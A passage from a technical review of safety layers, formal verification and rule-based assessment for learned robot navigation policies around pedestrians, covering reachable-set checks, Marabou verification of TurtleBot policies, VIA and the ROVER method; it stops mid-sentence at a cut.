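Liu and colleagues use two models to bound where a pedestrian could be after $t$ seconds. In the first, the person starts at the measured position $p_0$ with the measured velocity $v_0$ and can accelerate in any direction by up to 0.6 m/s². This puts them within $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.6 \times t^2$ of the predicted position $p_0 + v_0 t$. The second model ignores the current velocity and lets the person move in any direction at up to 2.0 m/s, roughly the speed at which people change from walking to running. This puts them within $2.0\,t$ of $p_0$. A walker should satisfy both limits, so the safety layer keeps only the area where the two circles overlap and enlarges it to allow for a body 54 cm across.

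Take a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s, the top speed in the study. The control delay is 0.1 s, and the robot is assumed to brake at 1.5 m/s². It travels 0.15 m before the brakes act and another

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 1.5} = 0.75\ \text{m}$$

while braking, so it stops after 0.90 m and 1.1 s. In that time, a person free to move at 2.0 m/s covers 2.2 m. A fixed field therefore has to reach about 3.1 m, plus an allowance for the two bodies, which is already more than the 3.0 m that SICK's scanner can protect.

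A tracked walker can deviate from the predicted position by at most $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.6 \times 1.1^2 = 0.36$ m. Liu and colleagues also allow for errors of 0.1 m in the measured position and 0.1 m/s in the measured velocity, which add another 0.21 m.

The saving depends heavily on which way the person is walking. Suppose a woman is walking at 1.3 m/s ahead of the robot in the same direction. With these numbers, the check would let the robot follow about 20 cm behind her at full speed, because it predicts that she will keep moving out of the way. If she is walking towards the robot, she could come 2.0 m closer in 1.1 s, so the robot needs a gap of about 2.9 m, hardly less than with a fixed field.

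### The robot in a simulated crowd

Liu and colleagues compared three safety layers in simulation, using the same planner with each. The first was a fixed field of the kind used with ISO 13482, with a warning zone that slowed the robot and a protective zone that stopped it. The second checked a braking manoeuvre but assumed that people could move at full speed in any direction. The third was their own check.

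The map measured 24 m by 30 m, and either 25 or 60 simulated pedestrians walked round it in a loop. The robot travelled about 23 m through the stream of people, moving with it, across it or against it. There were ten arrangements of pedestrians for each condition and 180 runs in total.

| Pedestrians | Fixed field, m/s | Full-speed assumption, m/s | Liu and colleagues' check, m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
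| 25, same direction | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| 25, crossing | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 25, oncoming | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 60, same direction | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 60, crossing | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| 60, oncoming | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

When moving with the dense stream, the robot kept up with the people around it, at 0.92 m/s compared with 0.27 m/s for the fixed field. Against the stream it moved at only 0.15 m/s, compared with 0.10 m/s for the fixed field, and took more than two and a half minutes to travel 23 m. The gain was smaller because, as the worked example shows, tracking does little to shorten the gap needed for an oncoming person.

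The robot travelled almost the same distance in every condition, so it was slowing down for people instead of going round them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the planner, which treated pedestrians as stationary obstacles. They did not test a policy trained among moving people, which might choose routes that the check rejects less often.

In all 180 runs, the moving robot never hit anyone, whichever layer it used. The simulation therefore shows how much time each layer added, but not which layer is safer. The test conditions were also favourable, because the simulator gave the safety layer each pedestrian's position and velocity, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors, and the simulated pedestrians tried to avoid the robot. The case for safety depends on the proof, which holds only if people move within the limits it assumes.

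### The 241 failed predictions

Liu and colleagues tested those limits on labelled video of 420 pedestrians on a street in Zurich. They took a person's position and velocity at one moment, computed the reachable sets for the next 1.6 seconds, and checked whether the person stayed inside them. The person did so in 19,843 of 20,084 cases, or 98.8%. Of the 241 failures, 229 involved people moving faster than 2.0 m/s and 12 involved people changing direction too sharply.

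"Provably" therefore has a narrower meaning than a hospital manager might suppose. Liu and colleagues proved that the robot will be at rest before any collision, provided everyone nearby keeps to the two limits and the measurements are accurate enough. In 241 cases (1.2%) somebody broke a limit, and for that moment the proof did not apply. A collision would also require the person to move into the robot's path, so 1.2% is not a collision rate, but a robot in a busy corridor makes this kind of prediction many thousands of times a day. The study's cases are also not independent, because each pedestrian contributed 48 on average, so a few people in a hurry may account for most of the failures.

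The limit on pedestrian acceleration is weaker than the 12 failures suggest. Liu and colleagues chose 0.6 m/s² from the motion of people in the same video they tested on, so few of those people were likely to exceed it. At that limit, a woman walking at 1.3 m/s needs 2.2 seconds and 1.4 m to stop. Most people can stop within a step or two, and in a hospital they often do when a door opens or a phone rings. If she stopped within half a second, a robot following 20 cm behind her at 1.5 m/s would hit her at a relative speed of about 0.8 m/s, even if it reacted at once.

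Raising the model's limit to 2.6 m/s² would cover her sudden stop, but the robot would have to follow about 1.25 m behind her. That is much more than 20 cm, but still well short of the 3.1 m that a fixed field needs. The method would therefore keep part of its advantage under more cautious assumptions, although the speeds in the simulation would fall.

Liu and colleagues consider their pedestrian model suitable for places such as production plants, where the operator can require people to walk without abrupt turns. For other places, they suggest raising the model's limits, or detecting unusual behaviour and switching to a more cautious model. A restaurant or a children's ward would need one of these changes.

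### Corners, trackers and running children

The check computes reachable sets only for people the robot has detected. If a wall hides someone, the stored braking manoeuvre does not account for them, and the proof fails even if the calculation is correct. Liu and colleagues say that their pedestrian model cannot be used in this case and that the robot has to allow for someone appearing at full speed at any time. In the earlier example, a woman comes into view 1.5 m away, walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s. With the braking and delay used above, the robot would have to reach the corner at no more than about 0.95 m/s to stop before they met.

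Tracking errors are a more basic problem because they undermine the main argument for a safety layer. A laser scanner only has to detect that something is there, but the check by Liu and colleagues needs software that picks out every person and estimates their velocity. They report that the trackers of the time were not accurate or reliable enough, especially for velocity. An error of 0.4 m/s, four times what they allow for, shifts the predicted position by 0.44 m over 1.1 seconds. If the tracker misses someone, the robot behaves as if the space were empty. Modern trackers are often trained networks themselves, so the part that nobody can check in full may have moved from the steering to the perception. One remedy is to keep a certified scanner as a last resort. Molina and colleagues did this on their trucks, where the tracker updated people's positions about nine times a second.

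A child running at 3 m/s exceeds the 2.0 m/s limit assumed by both the fixed field and the new check. The child covers 3.3 m in the 1.1 seconds the robot needs to stop, but both methods allow for only 2.2 m. The new check has an additional weakness. Its first model predicts that the child will keep running at about 3 m/s, while its second model rules out speeds above 2.0 m/s. After about a quarter of a second, the two models' circles no longer overlap, so the predicted set is empty. A literal implementation of the formula would then accept the command, because the set contains no position where the robot could hit the child. A programmer who notices this case can easily handle it.

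Passive safety does not cover people who walk into a stationary robot or soup spilled by hard braking, so those hazards need separate measures.

### Safety layers on trained policies

Some of the safety layers that developers now put on learned navigation are simple. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes a robot that leads a blind person and can steer with a trained policy. A filter reads the raw laser measurements and gradually reduces the robot's forward speed as it approaches an obstacle, reaching zero at a critical distance. The developers added the filter partly because the policy may deliberately steer the robot close to obstacles to leave more room for the person. The filter's main purpose is to protect the robot from damage, so it is not evidence that the person holding the handle is safe.

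Many research systems use a control barrier function. This is a formula $h$ that is positive when the robot is in a safe state and zero at the edge of safety. The filter changes the policy's command as little as possible while ensuring that

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h.$$

For example, suppose $h$ is the spare distance to an obstacle in metres and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. The robot may then close that distance at up to 1 m/s when it has 1 m to spare, but at no more than 0.2 m/s when it has 20 cm.

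The guarantee holds only if the motors can always carry out a command that satisfies the inequality. Kim argues that researchers often assume this without checking it. In his simulations of a robot with limited acceleration, collisions ranged from none at the most cautious settings to as many as 82% of trials at the most permissive. He also tested a filter on a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and it reduced collisions from 19.4% to 10.8% of 500 runs across a space with 20 moving obstacles. He attributes the remaining collisions to conflicts between the constraints for different obstacles, which can leave no command that satisfies them all, and to the filter's discrete time steps, which only approximate the mathematics. The stored braking manoeuvre of Liu and colleagues deals with the first problem, because the robot can always fall back on it.

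Methods for computing reachable sets have also developed since 2017. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trains networks to estimate the positions and speeds from which a robot can still avoid a collision, because the exact calculation is too slow to repeat for every new scene. The network's output can only reduce the measured distance to an obstacle, so an error can never make a detected obstacle's own position count as safe. The network can still underestimate how early the robot must brake. In his simulations and experiments on real robots, the method avoided collisions better than filters based on distance alone or designed by hand.

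Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, give the most direct evidence on learned indoor navigation. They first built a conventional barrier filter, the "teacher", inside a photorealistic simulation of each test site, where it could use the true positions of the obstacles. They then trained a network, the "student", to reproduce the teacher's corrections using only the robot's speed, the policy's proposed command and three recent images from an ordinary camera.

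Yoo and colleagues tested the student on three policies, one trained by imitation, one by reinforcement learning, and ViNT. Averaged over all the simulated tests, it cut the share of runs that ended in a collision with a person from 21.6% to 10.8%. With the teacher, the share was still 7.3%. They had restricted the teacher to people who appeared in the last few camera images, so that the student could learn to copy it, which meant it could miss a person coming from the side. They also gave the teacher a safety margin for changes in a person's walking speed or direction. Without that margin, the student's share of runs ending in a collision with a person rose to 15.3%.

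On a real robot, they ran each policy ten times with the filter and ten times without it at each site, with five people who did not appear in the training data. Their two indoor sites, a lobby and a library, give these totals for the three policies together:

| Outcome of 60 indoor runs | Policy alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 25 | 42 |
| Hit a person | 21 | 9 |
| Hit a wall or other fixed obstacle | 13 | 4 |
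| Ran out of time | 1 | 5 |

The drop from 21 to 9 collisions with people is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and the filter also helped the robot reach its goal more often. But nine collisions in 60 runs is far too many for a ward or a restaurant, and the student has no proof of safety. Because the student is a trained network, engineers cannot check it as they would a short braking calculation. Yoo and colleagues also trained a separate filter for each site, so a hospital that wanted one would first need a simulation of its own corridors.

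## Checking trained policies with a solver: 780 policies for one small robot

A safety layer limits the harm a bad command can do, but it does not improve the command. If a policy keeps steering at people, the layer brakes repeatedly, and a robot that keeps turning on the spot in a doorway may never trigger it. Engineers therefore have good reason to examine the trained network directly. If the network is small, a solver can prove whether it behaves as required for every input in a chosen range.

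### A network small enough to check by hand

Neural network verification needs a trained network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. The output condition is usually the negation of the property, so it describes the behaviour that engineers want to exclude. The solver searches for an input that meets both conditions. If it finds one, it reports SAT (satisfiable) and returns the input as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, it reports UNSAT, and the property holds for every input that meets the input condition.

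*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a tiny network that has two inputs and one output. For the inputs 2 and 3, the network first computes two weighted sums, 20 and −7. The next layer replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves 20 and 0. A final weighted sum gives the output, 40.

Suppose the output must always stay below 7. The solver looks for any input that gives 7 or more, because one is enough to refute the property. The pair (2, 3) is a counterexample, and Amir and colleagues give another, (0, 2), with an output of 22.

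Proving that no counterexample exists takes more work. The step that replaces negative numbers with zero, called a ReLU, follows one of two straight lines depending on the sign of its input. Once the solver fixes the sign at every ReLU, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can determine whether any input meets the conditions. The tiny network has two ReLUs and therefore four combinations of signs, while a network with 32 ReLUs has $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion.

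Solvers skip most of these cases by calculating with ranges. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, gives an example with one input between 0 and 2 and the other between 1 and 5. Passing these ranges through a small network gives an output between 6 and 56. This range is wider than the true one because the calculation ignores the links between intermediate values. If the property requires an output above 7, the result is inconclusive. Splitting the first input's range in half and calculating each half separately narrows the output to between 8 and 54, which proves the property.

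The general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. In practice, the time a solver needs depends heavily on the network and the property.

### The robot and the six properties

Amir and colleagues used a solver called Marabou to check policies for the TurtleBot 3, a research robot 19 cm tall. Like the very simple robot in the earlier count of inputs, it has seven laser beams, 30° apart, that measure up to 1 m. The policy's nine inputs are the seven laser readings and the direction and distance of the goal. They feed two layers of 16 ReLU units, followed by three outputs that score the possible actions: move 5 cm forward, turn 30° left or turn 30° right. The robot takes the action with the highest score.

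This gives the network 483 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. Earlier networks for the task had layers of 64 units, but the team chose 16 because the smaller networks did about as well and were quicker to verify.

They trained policies in simulation with three reinforcement learning algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO) and kept only those that succeeded in at least 96% of training runs. This left 780 policies, 260 from each algorithm. The policies were all about equally good when judged by success rate.

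Three of the six properties concern collisions with an obstacle straight ahead, 30° to the left or 30° to the right. The sensor sits in the middle of the robot, so the body accounts for the first 13.5 cm of a reading. An obstacle that reads 18.5 cm or less is therefore within 5 cm of the body, which is one step forward. For an obstacle straight ahead, the input condition is

$$x_{\text{ahead}} \in [0.135,\ 0.185], \qquad x_i \in [0.2,\ 1] \ \text{for the other six beams},$$

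in metres, with the goal in any direction and not yet reached. The other beams read at least 20 cm, so the robot has room to turn away. The forbidden output is a higher score for moving forward than for either turn.

Marabou usually finished such a query within seconds, whereas testing the region value by value would take centuries.

The other three properties concern loops. The robot may alternate between right and left turns endlessly, or keep circling in one direction. This doesn't hurt anyone, but the robot never reaches its destination and may block someone's way.

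A loop involves several decisions in a row, and the readings for each must fit the ones before, which is hard to express without a map. The team's solution, the sliding window, relies on the robot turning by exactly the angle between two adjacent beams. When it turns right, whatever was straight ahead now lies in the first beam to the left, at the same distance. Six of the seven readings move over by one place, and the seventh is new. A full circle takes 12 turns, and the sliding window reduces the number of separate readings needed from 84 to 12. Once the robot is back where it started with the same readings, it will repeat the circle forever, because the policy always responds to the same input in the same way.

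### Two policies out of 780

Checking six properties on each of the 780 policies took 4,680 queries. The table shows how many of each algorithm's 260 policies had a violation that the solver found. The numbers in brackets are queries that ended without an answer.

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
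| Collision, obstacle to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating turns | 260 | 145 | 214 (1) |
| Full circles to the left | 56 (127) | 5 (70) | 26 (36) |
| Full circles to the right | 56 (143) | 120 (43) | 30 (32) |

Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property, and 26 of the remaining 28 failed a loop check. Only two policies passed all six checks, both trained with PPO. Amir and colleagues also reproduced collisions and loops on a physical robot, so the violations were not just an artefact of the mathematics.

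A success rate of 96% still allows one failure in 25 runs, so some violations were to be expected. More strikingly, the success rate was a poor guide to how the policies differed. For example, Reinforce policies were far more likely to circle to the right than to the left, but their training scores did not reflect this.

The guarantee for the two policies with no violation found is weaker than an UNSAT result would normally provide. To compare the three algorithms fairly despite their different scoring scales, Amir and colleagues counted a collision violation only if moving forward outscored every other action by a clear margin. They set the margin for each algorithm so that it exceeded the gap between the best and second-best scores in 75% of ordinary decisions. But the robot moves forward whenever that action scores highest, even if the gap is smaller than the margin. A policy could therefore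 pass all three collision checks and still drive into an obstacle, and all 780 policies may have a violation.

The team also varied the distance to an obstacle straight ahead and used the solver to find the shortest distance at which each surviving policy could still command a forward step. For one policy this was slightly over 42 cm. The other never moved forward with an obstacle closer than 88 cm, which would make it nearly useless in a corridor where people stand around.

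Each query had a limit of 12 hours. Two-step queries usually took minutes, but the 12-step queries for full circles often took hours. Of all queries, 9.6% ran out of time, and all of these were 12-step queries. About 29% of the 12-step queries therefore went unanswered, including just over half of those for DDQN. A 12-step query contains 12 copies of the network, which brings the number of ReLUs from 32 to 384.

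Further training sometimes undid a good result. The 260 policies from each algorithm came from 52 random starting points, with five stages of training for each. Amir and colleagues found 21 cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO in which an earlier stage avoided full circles and a later one did not. A developer who retrains a policy therefore has to verify it again.

### Searching with gradients

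A gradient search can look for violations with less computation than a solver. It starts from one input, finds the small change that would most increase the score of the forbidden action, makes that change and repeats. Amir and colleagues ran 40 such steps for each policy and collision property, starting from the centre of the input range. The search found 1,421 violations, while the solver found 2,126. It found 88% of the solver's total for Reinforce policies but only 53% for DDQN.

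Restarting the search from many different points would probably have narrowed the gap. But a gradient search that finds no violations doesn't prove that the property holds, because even with more restarts it could have missed one.

### How often, and in which rooms

SAT means that at least one input violates the property, but it doesn't show how often the robot will encounter such an input. Corsi and colleagues introduced the violation rate to partly fill this gap. It is the share of the input region in which the policy violates the property. Their tool keeps splitting the region into smaller boxes until it can classify nearly all of them as safe or unsafe, then adds up the unsafe ones.

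The idea was tested on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid each other. In a set of dangerous encounters, networks with a violation rate of about 50% had an estimated collision rate of 14.2%, and one with a violation rate of about 5% had an estimated collision rate of 0.7%. The violation rate was therefore a useful guide to danger. However, another network satisfied all 15 standard properties for the task and still had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%, because the properties did not cover every way to collide.

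They also describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the real probability of failure. This is true only if the robot meets the violating inputs no more often than their share of the region would suggest. If the violations fill 1% of the region but include the readings beside the pillar where the robot turns towards its charger, the robot will meet them several times a day. Real failure frequencies have to be measured in runs in the building, and the number of runs needed is a statistical question.

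In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024), five policies for a robot with 15 laser readings violated the properties in 0.8% to 2.8% of the region and collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary simulated runs. Collisions were much more common when the team started runs close to violating inputs, occurring in 17% to 23% of them.

They also started four of the policies near the violating inputs of the fifth, and the collision rate stayed between 1% and 3%. Each policy had its own weak spots, so dangerous situations collected from one policy are a poor test for the next. The average violation rate rose with network size, from 1.7% with two layers of 32 units to 4.6% with six layers of 256. These averages cover only four policies each and vary a lot, but they are no evidence that a bigger network will behave more predictably.

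Random sampling can also estimate the violation rate. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) reports an average error of 0.69% with 100 samples. But if a policy violates a property in 0.8% of the region, 100 random samples will miss every violation about 45% of the time. Sampling is good enough for comparing poor policies, but the solver is worth using when someone needs to show that there are no violations.

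Trial runs can also miss violations. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) picked the five best of more than 250 policies for a simple simulated task. These policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, yet the solver found violations in all five. The team then ran a safety layer only in the regions where the solver had not proved the policy safe.

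Some counterexamples describe rooms that are rare in practice. The solver can set each of the seven distances separately, so it may return readings that alternate between near and far, as if the robot stood among thin poles. A flat wall 18 cm ahead would instead give about 21 cm in the beams 30° to either side and 36 cm in the next pair. Both patterns satisfy the input condition, so the solver may return either. A single-step query also does not show how the robot got there. A policy that reliably turned away from obstacles at half a metre might never come within 18 cm of one.

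The queries show very little about how the policy behaves around moving people. The policy receives the distances at one instant and has no memory, so a wall, a man waiting for the lift and a child walking towards the robot can all produce the same input. A person walking at 1.3 m/s crosses the sensor's 1 m range in 0.8 seconds. The loop queries assume that nothing around the robot moves. In one of Amir and colleagues' simulated examples, an extra obstacle to the left broke a loop, so a passer-by might free a robot that would otherwise turn forever.

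A pass on the collision properties applies to a person's leg as well as to a wall, but only if a beam hits it. The beams are about half a metre apart at their full range, so a leg 12 cm thick can go undetected between two of them until it is about 23 cm from the sensor, which is about 10 cm from the robot's body.

### VIA and sensor error

Sensor readings are never exact, and a small error can change a policy's command. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents VIA, a method that trains a policy to avoid the worst outcomes and then calculates how far the policy's commands could shift under a given sensor error.

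In the simulator, every step within 0.5 m of an obstacle costs one point, and coming within 0.4 m ends the run as a collision. Many methods limit the average cost $C$ of a run. VIA limits the conditional value at risk:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_u \left\{ u + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max(C-u,\ 0)\right] \right\}$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, this is the average cost of the worst tenth of runs. Suppose one policy has nine runs with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 30, while another has ten runs with a cost of 4 each. The first policy has a lower average cost (3 versus 4) but a higher conditional value at risk (30 versus 4), so VIA's limit of 10 would rule it out and accept the second.

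After training, He and colleagues check the positions that the robot passed through in its runs:

1. They allow each input to be wrong by up to 0.01 on the network's input scale and compute guaranteed bounds on the speed and turning rate that the policy could then command.
2. They take the lowest, middle and highest value of each, which makes nine combinations.
3. They simulate each combination for one control interval and check whether the robot stays more than 0.4 m from every obstacle on the map.

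The share of positions that pass is the margin measure. Only the bounds in the first step are a formal guarantee. The other steps test nine commands and could miss a collision caused by a command between them. The check does not prove that whole runs are safe, as He and colleagues make clear.

The study compared VIA with six other training methods on ten pairs of start and goal positions in a simulated 10 m by 10 m arena with eight cylinders and no people. All the methods used similar small networks.

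| Method | Reached goal | Collided | Average cost | Margin measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 76.7% | 15.0% | – | 98.4% |
| TD7 | 78.0% | 12.0% | – | 95.1% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
| RCPO | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

VIA did best on everything except average cost. Its success rate of 98.3% matches 59 successes in 60 runs, and RCPO's collision rate of 4.0% matches two collisions in 50 runs. If the samples were that small, the two methods differ by only one collision, which could easily be chance. The comparison with the weaker methods is more convincing, and so is a test in which He and colleagues changed only $\alpha$. Collisions fell from 12% when the limit applied to the worst 90% of runs to 1.7% when it applied to the worst 10%.

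RCPO had the lowest average cost, but VIA had the better margin. The cost counts the steps that the robot spent within 0.5 m of an obstacle, while the margin depends on what a slightly wrong reading could have made it do next. A robot that passes slowly along a wall at 0.45 m adds one to its cost at every step and may still pass every check. Another may stay clear of obstacles almost all the time but, for a step or two, head towards one so fast that a small error would take it too close. He and colleagues sensibly conclude that average cost alone is not enough to judge safety. However, the costs vary so much (1.17 ± 1.46 for RCPO and 1.52 ± 1.53 for VIA) that the order of these two could change if the experiment were repeated.

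A bigger problem with the margin measure is that a policy can score well and still collide often. TD3, which had no safety constraint, had the second-best score, 98.4%, but collided in 15% of runs. RCPO scored lower and collided about a quarter as often. The measure counts positions, but people care about whether a run ends in a collision. A run with 90 positions that fails the check only in the last five before a collision still scores 94%. Even in the TD3 runs that ended in a collision, 85.2% of positions passed. These runs also contributed little to the total, presumably because a collision cuts a run short.

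The check also looks only one control interval ahead. For VIA, the assumed sensor error changed the speed by about 0.02 m/s, which shifts the robot's position by 2 mm in a tenth of a second. A policy can therefore fail the check only when the robot is already very close to an obstacle. A policy steering the robot towards a cylinder two metres away would pass.

He and colleagues then ran VIA on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot, in a laboratory laid out like the simulation. In 500 trials, it reached the goal 90.0% of the time and collided 8.0% of the time. They attribute the drop in performance to factors including sensor noise and motor delays. The collision rate was almost five times the simulated rate, but the margin measure hardly changed, at 99.2% compared with 99.1% in simulation. They interpret this as a sign that the policy's caution carried over to the real robot. A hospital should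 give more weight to the roughly 40 collisions with stationary objects than to the margin measure.

### Larger networks and longer properties

The VIA networks had hidden layers of only 26 units, because the bounds become looser and slower to compute as a network grows. Checking each position still took 2.5 seconds, and checking a whole run took nearly four minutes.

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that many verification tools still work only on shallow or moderately deep networks in which signals flow one way through simple units such as ReLUs. The best robot policies increasingly use transformers, the design behind large language models, or diffusion models, which produce a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. Researchers have begun work on verifying such networks, but current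 tools can rarely analyse them.

Rules about a robot's behavior over time are also difficult. In an example from the survey, an office robot must keep returning to two offices, visit the break room at least once and never enter the conference room while it is in use. Solvers can handle a rule like this if engineers describe the building and the robot as a finite list of states, but the list quickly becomes too long, and the description is seldom realistic.

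Methods based on reachable sets work better for continuous movement. They can be used to prove, for example, that a robot reaches one area and always avoids another. Manganaris and colleagues find that versions which compute these sets forward step by step have succeeded mostly on small simulated systems with accurate motion models, such as drones and simplified cars. No such model exists for visitors to a hospital. Barrier functions scale well, but they can be used to prove little more than that the robot stays within a safe set.

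Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini reach a similar view in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). The tools for checking single decisions are the most mature, while checks over many steps lack even standard test problems. Policies with memory are harder to check because the solver has to consider every internal state that the robot's past could have produced. If it also includes states that no real history leads to, it may return counterexamples that could never happen.

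Accepting less certainty can save a lot of time. Marzari and colleagues report a comparison in which an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs on which a small network violated a property. A method based partly on sampling found about 90% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. The faster method can help find where a policy needs more training, but it does not prove that the remaining inputs are safe.

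An annual competition makes the tools' progress easier to follow. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of test problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers ran all the tools on standard hardware to compare their speed and the size of problem they could handle.

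Faster solvers will not be enough for robots that steer by camera, because a solver cannot check a policy without a precise input condition. An engineer can write "an obstacle within 18.5 cm" as a range of laser readings, but nobody can write down the range of pixel values that means "a person within half a metre" in every light and every kind of clothing. The usual alternative, which *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) describes, is to run the whole system in simulation and search the runs for violations. This covers only a sample of the possible runs, so it can miss violations.

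## Judging a policy by rules on its recorded runs: the ROVER study

A solver needs the network's weights, which an assessor often cannot get, for example because the manufacturer treats the policy as a trade secret. The network may also be too large for any solver. In either case, the assessor can still record the policy's runs and check them against written rules.

Sakano and colleagues published ROVER, a method of this kind, in November 2025. They call the assessor the regulator, although for a real product the law determines who may fill that role. The regulator writes the rules in signal temporal logic, a precise language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as distance and speed.

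### Rules with a margin

A basic statement in this language compares a quantity with a threshold, such as "the speed is at most 0.3 m/s". Other terms specify whether the statement must hold always, at some moment in the next second, or until something else happens. According to Manganaris and colleagues, the language dates from 2004, and engineers first applied it to robot controllers without learned parts.

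A program can check each recorded run against a rule and calculate the margin, usually called robustness, by which the run kept or broke it. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) gives the example of a signal that must never exceed 1.1. A recording that peaks at 1.052 has a margin of +0.048, and one that peaks at 1.298 has a margin of −0.198. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends such rules for scoring learned policies because a person then does not have to judge every run by hand.

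Suppose a hospital sets this rule for its corridors: whenever a person is within 1.5 m, the robot's speed must fall to 0.3 m/s or less within one second. At any given moment the robot complies if nobody is that close or if it slows down in time. Either is enough, so the margin at that moment is the larger of two numbers. The first is the distance minus 1.5. The second is the greatest value that 0.3 minus the speed reaches during the next second. The rule must always hold, so the run's margin is the smallest of these results:

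$$\rho = \min_{t}\ \max\Big(d(t) - 1.5,\ \max_{t \le s \le t+1}\big(0.3 - v(s)\big)\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the nearest person in metres and $v$ is the robot's speed in metres per second. In the following invented trace, a man walks slowly towards the robot, which starts to brake after half a second.

| Time, s | Distance, m | Speed, m/s | Distance − 1.5 | Best of 0.3 − speed, next second | Larger of the two |
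|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2.50 | 0.8 | 1.00 | −0.3 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.1 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 1.35 | 0.6 | −0.15 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.4 | −0.60 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.2 | −0.95 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The robot then stays at 0.2 m/s until the man has passed, so later moments also score 0.10. That is the smallest value in the last column, so the robot kept the rule by a margin of 0.10.

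If the robot had started to brake half a second later, the man would have been 1.30 m away at 1.0 s, and the robot would still have been moving at 0.4 m/s a second after that. The margin would have been −0.1, a violation. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes another kind of margin, which measures how much delay a run can tolerate. For this run, that margin is less than half a second.

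The size of a margin can depend on the choice of units when a rule combines different quantities. In the late-braking run, the two numbers at 1.0 s are −0.2 (metres) and −0.1 (metres per second), and the larger is −0.1. If the recording gave speeds in km/h, the second number would be −0.36 and the margin would be −0.2, although the robot did the same thing. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) calls this the scale problem. The change of units doesn't affect whether the run passes.

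The margin also depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that is slightly too fast beside one visitor can get the same score as one that is slightly too fast beside everyone it meets. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) addresses this weakness.

### A collision that passes

Now suppose a child steps out of a doorway 40 cm in front of a robot moving at 0.8 m/s. The robot does not brake, hits the child half a second later, and stops only because of the impact. Its speed has fallen to zero within one second, so it satisfies the rule. Its margin is 0.3, three times that of the robot that braked carefully for the man.

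The words "within one second" create a second loophole. A robot can drive past a patient at 1 m/s and still comply, as long as it slows briefly to 0.2 m/s once every second. The hospital could close this loophole by requiring the robot to stay at or below 0.3 m/s for as long as anyone is near. It would need a separate rule for the collision, forbidding any contact while the robot is moving.

A run in which nobody comes within 1.5 m also passes. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe the same problem with a rule that every request must receive an answer within five time units, which a recording without any requests satisfies. A hundred night-time runs through an empty corridor would therefore get a perfect score but provide no evidence about how the robot behaves around people. The assessor should count encounters as well as runs.

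### The regulator and the designer

In ROVER, the regulator collects a set of runs and calculates each run's margin for each rule. Besides the percentage of runs that kept the rule, three scores summarise the results:

- The total robustness value reflects the average margin over all runs.
- The largest robustness value is the margin of the worst violation.
- The average violation robustness value is the average margin of the runs that broke the rule.

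The regulator weights the rules by importance, combines the results into a safety score and sends it to the designer with recommendations. If all three summary scores are strongly negative, it recommends improving the policy. If the worst violation is far more severe than the average one, it asks for an analysis of unusual cases. The designer, who can inspect the policy's internals, decides whether to keep, retrain or replace it.

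Sakano and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot3, the small robot that Amir and colleagues also used. Its policy received 24 laser distances and the direction and distance of the goal. It chose among five turning rates while the robot moved at a constant speed, so it could not slow down for a person. The simulated arena measured 5 m by 5 m and contained only stationary obstacles. The regulator set three rules:

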